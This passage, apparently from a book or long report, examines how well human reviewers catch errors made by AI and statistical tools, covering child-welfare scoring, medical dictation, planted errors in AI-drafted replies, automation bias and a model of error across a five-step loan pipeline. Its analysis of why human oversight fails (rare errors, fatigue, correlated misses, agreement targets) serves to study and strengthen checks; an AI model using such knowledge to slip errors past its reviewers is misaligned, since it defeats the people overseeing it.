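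The hospital's records don't contain the −0.05, because nobody observes what would have happened without the alerts. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment. If treatment lowers a treated patient's risk by 50 percentage points, and the alerts raise the share of patients treated from 4% to 14%, the alerts' effect is −0.5 × (0.14 − 0.04), or −0.05. This calculation needs a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works. Getting one from hospital records requires assuming that no unrecorded factor influenced both who got treated and how they fared. Nobody can test that assumption, and doctors often act on things they don't write down.

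In their simulations, alerts that raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points distorted the observed sensitivity by about 40% and the positive predictive value by about 65%, relative to the true values. These results come from a preprint and simulated interventions, so they don't show how large the distortion is in any real hospital. But Ansari and colleagues warn that a hospital that relied on the observed figures might alter or abandon a model that worked. If developers retrained the model on records like Mercer's, it could also learn to give similar patients low scores.

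The formulas leave out the corrections staff make when the model misses a patient. They compare the hospital with the model to the same hospital without it, where staff still treat patients on their own initiative. If a nurse notices the missed patient in time, the patient does not deteriorate and the missing alert counts as correct in both versions, so an evaluator who uses the formulas still credits the model with the nurse's work.

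Acting on alerts can also inflate a model's score. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, making the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert as true. A patient whom nobody treats can't count as a case. Wong and colleagues doubt that the effect was large in their study, because the rate of sepsis hadn't changed and the hospitals had used an earlier model's alerts before, but they write that the general problem has "no standard solution".

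### Cases with no outcome at all

Some human decisions prevent the outcome from being observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which gave this problem its name, uses bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that person, so the data contain no such outcome for anyone detained.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes facing the same problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. If the software would have refused someone a loan officer had approved, he could check whether that person had repaid. But, as with a high-side override, he had no repayment record for anyone the officer had refused.

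Suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants. A new model would also approve 600, of whom the officers approved 500, and 25 of those 500 defaulted. The officers rejected the other 100, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The model's default rate could be anywhere from about 4% (25 in 600), if all 100 would have repaid, to about 21% (125 in 600), if all would have defaulted. Collecting more data in the same way won't narrow that range.

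Suppose a bank's model gives high scores to applicants with forged payslips, and an experienced analyst refuses them because the typeface looks wrong. None of these applicants gets a loan, so none defaults. The bank's repayment data then contain no sign of the model's weakness, and a new model trained on the same data can't learn about it.

Researchers have found partial ways round the problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges release more people than others. An evaluator starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, since their outcomes are known, and has the algorithm choose the riskiest of them to detain until it is as strict as a second judge. The evaluator can then compare how many of the defendants released by each failed to return. This works only if the judges had similar cases.

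*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes learning from cases where experts consistently make the same decision. If every analyst refuses a certain kind of payslip, the developer can treat those applicants as bad risks even though none of them received a loan. The model then learns what the analysts know if they agree because they are right, but it learns their prejudice if that is why they agree.

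D'Amour's article is a commentary on a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which randomly assigns cases to people who have the software's advice or to people who don't. This trial can show which group decides better, despite the missing outcomes. It can give only a range for how well the software would decide alone. A bank could therefore learn whether the model helps its analysts, but the same data wouldn't show exactly how the model would perform without them.

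### A log is not yet a trace

Many modern systems log a great deal. The bank's audit log may show that at 9.14 a certain user changed O'Dowd's monthly pay from 240 to 2140, which preserves the old figure that was overwritten in the salary field.

However, the same entry would appear if O'Dowd had mistyped her pay and phoned to correct it, or if a dishonest clerk had inflated it to get a friend a loan. Somebody has to open the scan and see the crease to tell these cases apart. The log of the surname search is even less helpful, since two searches a few seconds apart could result from matching software that can't handle apostrophes or from the clerk's typing mistake. The caseworker's phone call about the duplicate application may have left only a change of status.

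According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, the most common alert in working hospital systems is a pop-up that the user must acknowledge before continuing. The log can show when a doctor acknowledged it, but not whether the doctor read it or agreed with it.

Logs are more useful when many cases are analysed together. Kamran and colleagues used the times of orders for thousands of patients to estimate when clinicians recognised sepsis, which showed how much the model depended on those clinicians. But analysts and engineers first had to check by hand that the data captured the right orders. The method also can't establish what any one doctor suspected, because a doctor may order a lactate test for reasons other than sepsis.

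The X-ray laboratory best supports the engineer's side. Luthra and colleagues could count the corrections there because the scientist and the AI agents worked by writing to each other, so their messages often contained reasons as well as actions. Even then, human annotators could not confirm every chain of events they rechecked. An intake clerk who corrects a salary doesn't have to explain it to anyone, so there is no message to analyse.

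The clerk could record the correction in a note as short as "creased scan, read as 240, image shows 2,140". A developer could then search for such notes, count the creased payslips and decide whether the reader needs work. But writing the note takes the clerk longer than fixing the salary, and other applicants are waiting.

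## How much of the error do people catch?

Because so few corrections are recorded, an organisation can seldom tell what share of errors its staff catch. Measuring this catch rate requires knowing about the errors that got past a check as well as those it stopped. Researchers have done this by studying a software fault that produced wrong scores, comparing medical notes with recordings of what the doctor said, and planting errors themselves. The measured rates run from about one in seven, for the Claude Code testers who were shown dangerous commands, to about nine in ten, for professional transcriptionists who edited medical notes.

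### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. For most reports, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family. In August 2016 the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses a family's administrative records to calculate a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from the home or that someone will report the child again. If the model's score for removal is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

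Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model calculated the score from incorrect inputs. In a hypothetical case, a family has had three earlier investigations, but the query returns zero and the worker sees a score of 12 instead of 17.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to find out whether workers notice when a score is wrong. They compared the score workers saw with the model's score recalculated from the correct inputs. Their data covered 11,802 reports, up to December 2017, in which the worker had a real choice.

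| What the screen showed | How it compared with the correct score | Share investigated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | About 30% |
| A mandatory label | All such cases | 66% |
| A mandatory label | The label was wrong | 57% |

The workers' decisions matched the correct score more closely than the one they saw. If they had simply followed the screen, the first two rows would show the same share. They couldn't see the correct score, but they could open the records behind it, where the family's history was intact, and they knew what the caller had said. A worker who saw three earlier investigations in the file would worry about the family whatever score the tool showed.

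The workers took the tool into account. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. The workers' corrections were also fairly reliable. When they investigated a family whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, the county later offered services more than half the time, compared with 15% for other families with the same displayed scores.

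Workers did less well with scores that were too high. Below the top band, an inflated score made little difference to how often they investigated, and a wrong mandatory label lowered the rate by only nine percentage points, to 57%. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, so 57% isn't the share of wrong labels that workers missed. But workers also rejected about a third of all mandatory labels, so they were only somewhat more likely to reject a wrong one than a right one.

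Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and the recalculation wasn't perfect. An adult's recorded role in a case can change as the case develops, so some "correct" scores may have used information the worker didn't have yet. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the false zeros. They also suggest that the workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. The workers corrected many individual cases, but the queries kept returning zeros.

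### Racial disparity in the same county

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues reported in 2022 that Allegheny's workers had also reduced a racial disparity in the tool's recommendations. The county then told them that their dataset had problems, including children listed under more than one identity number. They reran the analysis with corrected data and published both sets of results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The corrected figures below show the share of reported children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated.

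| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The tool never decided alone, so the first row shows what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score. The gap under the workers' decisions was less than half as large, but hardly different from the gap in their own earlier decisions. So the workers kept the tool from widening the disparity but did little to reduce the existing one.

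It's harder to say whether the workers also made the decisions more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither was clearly more accurate. They also objected to measuring accuracy by the outcome the tool predicts, because an investigation can itself affect whether a child is later removed, and the workers were not trying to predict removal.

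Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided this problem in *Better Together?* by using hospital records. In a randomised trial covering 4,681 observations in another American county, teams of about five child-protection workers could see a similar risk score for some reported families but not for others. Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the score was available, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall.

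The teams did not get this result by investigating more children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score led them to spend more time on recent changes in a family's situation, which the model had little information about. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the score alone would have. Legal and practical obstacles ruled out testing this directly with a group in which the algorithm alone made the decisions.

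### Who corrected the dictated notes?

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking, reports a favourable figure from medical dictation, where human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figure appears in a passage about clinicians who edit and approve drafts, so a reader could easily assume that clinicians made the corrections.

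The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) and are shares of notes with at least one such error. In 2016, 144 doctors at two American health organisations dictated the 217 notes. Software turned each recording into text, a medical transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. To find the errors at each stage, the researchers made their own transcript of each recording, replaying it at different speeds. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, including through billing or a lawsuit.

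| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software only | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%, and the doctors reduced what was left by about half. These are net figures, because a reviewer can also add errors. The doctors may have faced errors that were harder to catch, since the transcriptionists had already removed the rest. But some doctors can hardly have read the notes they signed. Transcriptionists mark an unintelligible word with question marks so that the doctor can fill it in, and 16 signed notes still contained these marks. In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note described a "groin mass" as a "grown mass".

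The software is now ten years old, and newer products make different errors. With ambient AI of the kind used in Irvine, the clinician also edits the draft without a transcriptionist checking it first. A hospital that expects its doctors to reduce the share of faulty notes to 7.8% is therefore relying on a result that came mostly from transcriptionists' work.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

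Biro and colleagues tested doctors without such help in a 2025 simulation. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
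- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed the errors in an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, so they caught about one in three. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and one doctor corrected all four. Only five dealt with the error about the child, even though the message described textbook symptoms.

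Depending on the error, 35 to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that assumes an edited draft has been checked would count these as successful reviews.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The sample was small, and no real patient was waiting for an answer, which may have made the doctors less careful. But nearly a quarter of the drafts contained a serious error, so the doctors had more chances to become suspicious than they might with an ordinary inbox.

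Clinicians in ordinary practice also reject most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. A dangerous draft does no harm if the doctor discards it and writes a new reply. The simulation is more relevant to the drafts that doctors keep, and doctors will probably keep more of them if the hospital improves their quality.

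### When the software's advice is wrong

The doctors in the message simulation might have missed the same errors in a colleague's draft. To measure automation bias, researchers need to know how well people do without automated advice, or with correct advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several such experiments in medicine. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard risk categories with the help of suggestions. The researchers had written these suggestions, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

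| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real screening software, and the answers had no real consequences.

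Results from real screening look better. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who worked with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two human readers. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings did not rise. The trial doesn't show how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists corrected, but it does show that overall results can improve even when people depend on software to some extent. This can happen when the software is right often enough to outweigh the errors that people accept from it.

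Output from language models is harder to review, because it is often a whole diagnosis rather than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases.

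Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group listed the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%. Only half of the second group's advice was flawed, so if they did as well as the first group on the other three cases, they were right in roughly 62% of the cases with bad advice. These doctors did much worse because of the errors, but they still resisted most of them, at least on the main diagnosis. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether training helped.

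*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors copied what a chatbot gave them. A classification program could barely distinguish the notes of specialists who had received the chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had not, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence about whether doctors catch errors, because accepting a rare wrong assessment would hardly change the average note.

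### Correcting errors and spoiling right answers

A catch rate covers only the cases where the software is wrong. A reviewer who rejected every output, including the correct ones, would have a perfect catch rate. To find out whether people improve the result, researchers also have to count the correct outputs that people overrule.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people performed alone, how the AI performed alone and how the two performed together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

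They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores. A g of 0.5 means that one group did better on average by half a standard deviation.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
| --- | --- |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
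| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 (not significant) |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. People improved the results of a weaker AI but worsened those of a stronger one (third and fourth rows), which is especially relevant to anyone adding a human check to a pipeline.

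In one set of experiments with the same design, people and an AI sorted bird photographs and looked for fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. On the reviews, people alone were right only 55% of the time and the combination 69%. Adding people therefore cut the AI's errors per 100 cases from 27 to 10 on the birds but raised them from 27 to 31 on the reviews, where people must have changed more right answers to wrong than wrong to right.

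Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That would explain the pattern, but they didn't test it. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and most predate today's language models. Later evidence still fits the pattern, though. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked on difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

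I would not conclude from this that a bank or hospital should remove the person whenever its software scores higher. The experiments measured one outcome, such as accuracy, on tasks where both the person and the software could give a complete answer. They included few checks like the one at Ruth O'Dowd's bank, where a clerk can open the payslip and see that the software has misread a number. A clerk who does that is better than the software on that payslip, even if the software reads payslips more accurately on average.

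### Why some checks catch more

In the better results, the reviewer had information from somewhere other than the software's output. Allegheny's workers had the family's records and the call, and the transcriptionists had the recording. Likewise, the suppliers in the credit-slider experiment improved on the model only for customers about whom the model had little information. Grimon and Mills also think such independent information was important to their teams' success, as was having several people discuss each family.

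Independent information helps only if people use it. The message about the sick child contained everything a doctor needed, but three out of four still missed the error. A warning might have told them where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, tested one on 72 doctors, who received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure, and a traffic light won't help if the other models make the same mistake.

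Checking also takes time. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues review, clinicians took an average of four and a half minutes to edit one AI-drafted note. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more often when its output is harder to verify. A misread salary takes seconds to check against a scan, but to check a diagnosis, a doctor may have to work out the whole case again and so repeat the work the software was supposed to save.

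Omissions are often harder to catch than false statements. A doctor who reads in a draft note that a patient takes 400 mg of a drug may remember that it was 40 mg, but if the draft leaves the drug out, nothing on the page looks wrong. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI systems left out about 3.5% of the sentences in a consultation that belonged in the note and made up about 1.5% of the sentences in the notes. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Among the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% by themselves and only 39% with the AI. They seem to have found the absence of a mark reassuring.

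Yet the hotline workers in Allegheny were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They had to decide what to do about every call, whatever its score, and the call itself could be alarming. The nurses at Duke, by contrast, had little reason to look at a patient whom the app had not flagged.

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects, in a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned to expect none and stopped searching sooner.

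Experiments with planted errors are difficult to apply to real work. In the studies described here, between a fifth and a half of the AI's outputs were typically wrong, because researchers can't ask a doctor to read a thousand drafts to see what happens with two errors. In real work, higher stakes might make people more careful, while rarer errors would make them less careful. These studies don't show which effect is larger. Better software can lower the catch rate by making errors rarer, although the total number of errors that get through may still fall.

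Repetition may affect how many errors people catch, regardless of how rare the errors are. The Claude Code testers stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on. Fatigue could explain this, but so could a growing belief that the commands were safe. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give some testers a break and remind others that dangerous commands do occur.

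Finally, an employer can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the software. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure and productivity targets push reviewers to accept its output routinely. His article is an opinion piece, and direct experiments on such targets are hard to find. But in 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted. The company said that the algorithm was a guide and did not decide what the insurance covered.

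A target for how often reviewers agree with the software limits how many errors they can correct. Suppose an insurer's software decides 10% of claims wrongly, and the insurer expects its reviewers to agree with the software at least 95% of the time. A reviewer who meets the target can overrule at most 5% of decisions, so even one who never overrules a correct decision can correct at most half of the errors, and has to let through any others they spot.

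## How do scattered checks add up to the reliability of the whole?

A measured catch rate describes one check, but a loan application or an insurance claim goes through several. The usual way to estimate the reliability of a whole process is to multiply the reliability of its steps. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026), a paper from a company that builds workflow software, calculates that a ten-step process succeeds 35% of the time if each step works 90% of the time. It adds that the true figure can be worse if several steps fail for the same reason, or better if people step in. Ruth O'Dowd got her loan because five people stepped in, and a slightly longer calculation can include such interventions.

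### Five steps and 10,000 applications

Suppose O'Dowd's bank handles 10,000 applications a year. At each of the five steps, the software introduces an error into 2% of the applications that are still error-free. A person at that step then catches 60% of the errors present, including any left over from earlier steps. Both percentages are invented, though 60% is well within the range of measured catch rates.

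At the first step, the software introduces errors into 200 applications. The intake clerk corrects 120 of them and misses 80. At the second step, the software introduces errors into 2% of the 9,920 correct applications, or 198. Adding the 80 that the first clerk missed makes 278 wrong applications. The second clerk corrects 167 of these and misses 111.

In symbols, let x_(k−1) be the share of applications that are wrong when they reach step k, e the share of sound applications that the step spoils, and c the catch rate. The software adds e(1 − x_(k−1)) to the errors already there, and the person leaves a share 1 − c of the total:

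x_k = (1 − c)[x_(k−1) + e(1 − x_(k−1))], starting from x_0 = 0.

The table applies the formula to all five steps. Because of rounding, some rows are off by one.

| Step | Wrong on arrival | Newly spoiled | Corrected | Still wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Document reading | 0 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 2. Data matching | 80 | 198 | 167 | 111 |
| 3. Scoring | 111 | 198 | 185 | 124 |
| 4. Policy rules | 124 | 198 | 193 | 128 |
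| 5. Approval and booking | 128 | 197 | 196 | 130 |
| Total | | 991 | 861 | 130 |

The bank gets 98.7% of its decisions right. An auditor who saw only the finished files would estimate each step's error rate at about 0.26%, when it is actually 2%.

A log of corrections would help, but only if the bank kept one at every step. A log kept only at the last step would include 196 corrections and miss the other 665, more than three quarters of the total.

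The number of wrong applications hardly rises after the third step, because by then people correct about as many errors as the software adds. Even a pipeline with fifty such steps would end with 132 wrong applications. Without checks, the number would keep rising.

| Checks in place | Wrong at the end |
| --- | --- |
| All five, each catching 60% | 130 |
| All except the first | 133 |
| All except the last | 326 |
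| All five, each catching 30% | 378 |
| None | 961 |

Halving the catch rate nearly triples the number of errors. Dropping the last check adds 196 errors, while dropping the first adds only three, because four other people can still catch the document reader's mistakes. With all five checks in place, 130 errors remain, of which 79 come from the last step and two from the first.

The formula assumes that everyone further down the line can still recognise a misread payslip, but the lending manager, who sees only a summary, often can't. This result therefore doesn't justify cutting the intake clerk's job. If people can catch only the errors made at their own step, the bank ends with 394 wrong applications even with all five checks in place, and dropping any one check raises the number to 510. The bank has to find out what each person can see before it decides which check to drop.

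The formula also treats the software's errors at different steps as unrelated. If they were, an application like O'Dowd's, with an error at all five steps, would turn up about once in 300 million. But an unusual name or a complicated job may well lead to errors at several steps. In the extreme case, where the same 200 applications had errors at every step, only those 200 would be wrong without any checks, instead of 961.

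### Two checks that miss the same errors

In the five-step calculation, each person has a 60% chance of catching an error, even one that others have already missed. This is reasonable only if their misses are independent, meaning that one person missing an error doesn't change the chance that the next person will miss it too. Two independent checks that each catch 60% of errors let through 40% of 40%, or 16%. If both people miss the same errors, 40% get through, the same as with one check.

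Engineers who estimate human error in nuclear power plants have a standard way to calculate the values in between. It comes from a 1983 handbook for THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which sets five levels of dependence between one failure and the next. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) combines THERP's five equations into one. If a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1, and k is the second person's ordinary chance of missing an error, then the second person's chance of missing an error that the first person also missed is a + (1 − a)k. With k at 40%, the equation gives the following results.

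| Level of dependence | Value of a | Second person misses what the first missed | Errors that get past both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 40% | 16% |
| Low | 0.05 | 43% | 17% |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 49% | 19% |
| High | 0.50 | 70% | 28% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 40% |

If an error in the loan pipeline that has slipped past one person has a 70% chance of slipping past each later one, the same calculation leaves the bank with 219 wrong applications instead of 130. With complete dependence, the bank ends with 394, the same number as when people can see only their own step's errors, because in both cases an error that gets past the first person who could catch it is never caught.

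The THERP values for the middle three levels have a weak basis. Yang and Park write that the handbook gave no documented reason for them and recommended revising them when data became available. Yet engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park's own early estimates, from students who started up a simulated reactor, range from about 0.2 to 1 for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate depends on one or two trials in which both actions failed, and a pair that never failed together would have had an estimate of zero. The same student performed both actions, so these figures may not apply to two clerks.

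### Why people miss the same errors

Two people can miss the same errors without influencing each other. Boring, a researcher at Idaho National Laboratory, argues that dependence between errors comes from shared working conditions rather than from the first error. Suppose two clerks each catch 80% of errors on quiet days and 40% on busy days, and half of the errors arrive on each kind of day. Both clerks average 60%. On quiet days 4% of the errors get past both of them, and on busy days 36% do, so 20% get past both overall, compared with 16% if their misses were independent.

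Some errors are also harder than others for everybody. A salary of £240 is easy to spot, but a credit file that belongs to another R. O'Dowd with an ordinary record is hard. If people catch 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half, they again average 60%, but two people in a row will both miss 25% of the errors. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the same difficulty in aircraft design. A 20-pound swan will strain every engine built to swallow 4-pound birds, however much the engines differ.

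Two checks that rely on the same data can fail together almost every time. In June 1996, the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 shut down after producing a number too large for it to handle. An identical backup made the same calculation and shut down within milliseconds of it. A credit analyst and a lending manager who both read the same wrong salary field have a similar problem. The remedy is to give the second person a different source. The lending manager could compare the salary with the payments into O'Dowd's account, much as ships' navigators compare a satellite position with bearings on landmarks. Downer reports that in experiments, backups with different designs failed together less often than identical ones, though still more often than independent ones would.

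One person can also make the same mistake in several checks. The same maintenance staff once refitted the oil lines on all three engines of an airliner without the seals that prevent leaks. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same job on each engine.

### Sagan on redundancy

So far the two people have paid no attention to each other. If they know about each other, they may also work differently. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards on its nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons:

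- Common-mode error. An added part can bring down the whole system. Every new guard is also a possible accomplice for the attackers.
- Social shirking. People do less when they expect others to do the job.
- Overcompensation. People who feel safer take more risks.

All three have counterparts in a loan office. A new reviewer with permission to edit files can damage them. An intake clerk who knows that four colleagues will see the file may only glance at the payslip, while the lending manager assumes the clerk read it properly. In the formula, this shirking lowers c at both steps. A bank that trusts its staff to catch errors may buy a cheaper, less accurate document reader, which raises e.

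The size of these effects matters a great deal. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, examines Sagan's numerical illustration of shirking, in which a single guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard would multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if the guards are otherwise independent.

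| Guards | Subtract 15 points for each added guard | Multiply by 0.85 for each added guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, three guards are worse than two and six are useless, whereas under Bunn's, extra guards soon stop helping but do little harm. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which assumption was closer to the truth, and that people might even become more effective in a larger group, for example because guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. Simulations can't settle the matter either. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) presents one based on Sagan's hypotheses. In it, common-mode error made extra guards counterproductive and shirking made that worse, but these results depend on how strong the modeller chose to make each effect.

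Real failures are hard to interpret too. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed its switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. The design researcher Don Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), suspects that the error survived partly because there were so many reviewers. Another possible explanation is that they all relied on the same documents.

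### When two nurses check the same dose

Hospitals provide better evidence because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. The second nurse can work out the dose separately, or hear the first nurse's answer and agree with it, which researchers call a primed check.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers followed 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses to children in hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double-checks, but only about 1% of these were fully independent, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of such studies by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026). Primed double-checks took more than six minutes on average and did no better than single checks at reducing errors or their severity. The nurses weren't randomly assigned to a kind of check, so other differences between the doses could have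 affected the comparison. Still, the result looks much more like complete dependence between the two checks than independence. If each check catches 60% of errors, a hospital that treated two signatures as independent checks would expect 16% of errors to get through, but the true share could be close to 40%.

The nurses had practical reasons for working this way. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes primed checks as a way to get the required second signature when staff or time was short. Some nurses also saw no point in recalculating a familiar dose, and one said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

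Trials suggest that a second nurse can help, but not reliably. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that pairs of nurses in a simulation caught more errors than nurses checking alone but still missed many. In a later simulation trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), each nurse in a pair checked everything separately. This improved results for experienced nurses but not for those early in their careers, and it took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The researchers warn that even separate checks are prone to social loafing, which Sagan calls shirking, and suggest that hospitals might gain more by improving single checks.

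### Harmful corrections and costly errors

The formula assumes that people never introduce errors into sound applications. If the person at each step also wrongly changed one sound application in 200, the bank would end up with 209 wrong applications instead of 130.

At the last check, the reviewer receives 326 wrong applications and 9,674 sound ones, and corrects 196 of the wrong ones. If the reviewer also spoiled 2% of the sound ones, that would add about 193 errors and cancel almost the whole benefit. If better software reduced the wrong applications reaching this check to 50, the reviewer would correct 30, and spoiling 0.3% of the sound ones would cancel that. So a reviewer who helps when the software is poor can become harmful as it improves, even while working just as carefully.

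Downer makes a similar point with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8%. With four it is 3.9%, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power.

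The formula also gives every error equal weight. Suppose that of 1,000 errors, 900 would cost the bank £10 each and 100 would cost £5,000 each. Two teams each catch 600 of them.

| | Small errors caught | Large errors caught | Cost of the errors missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
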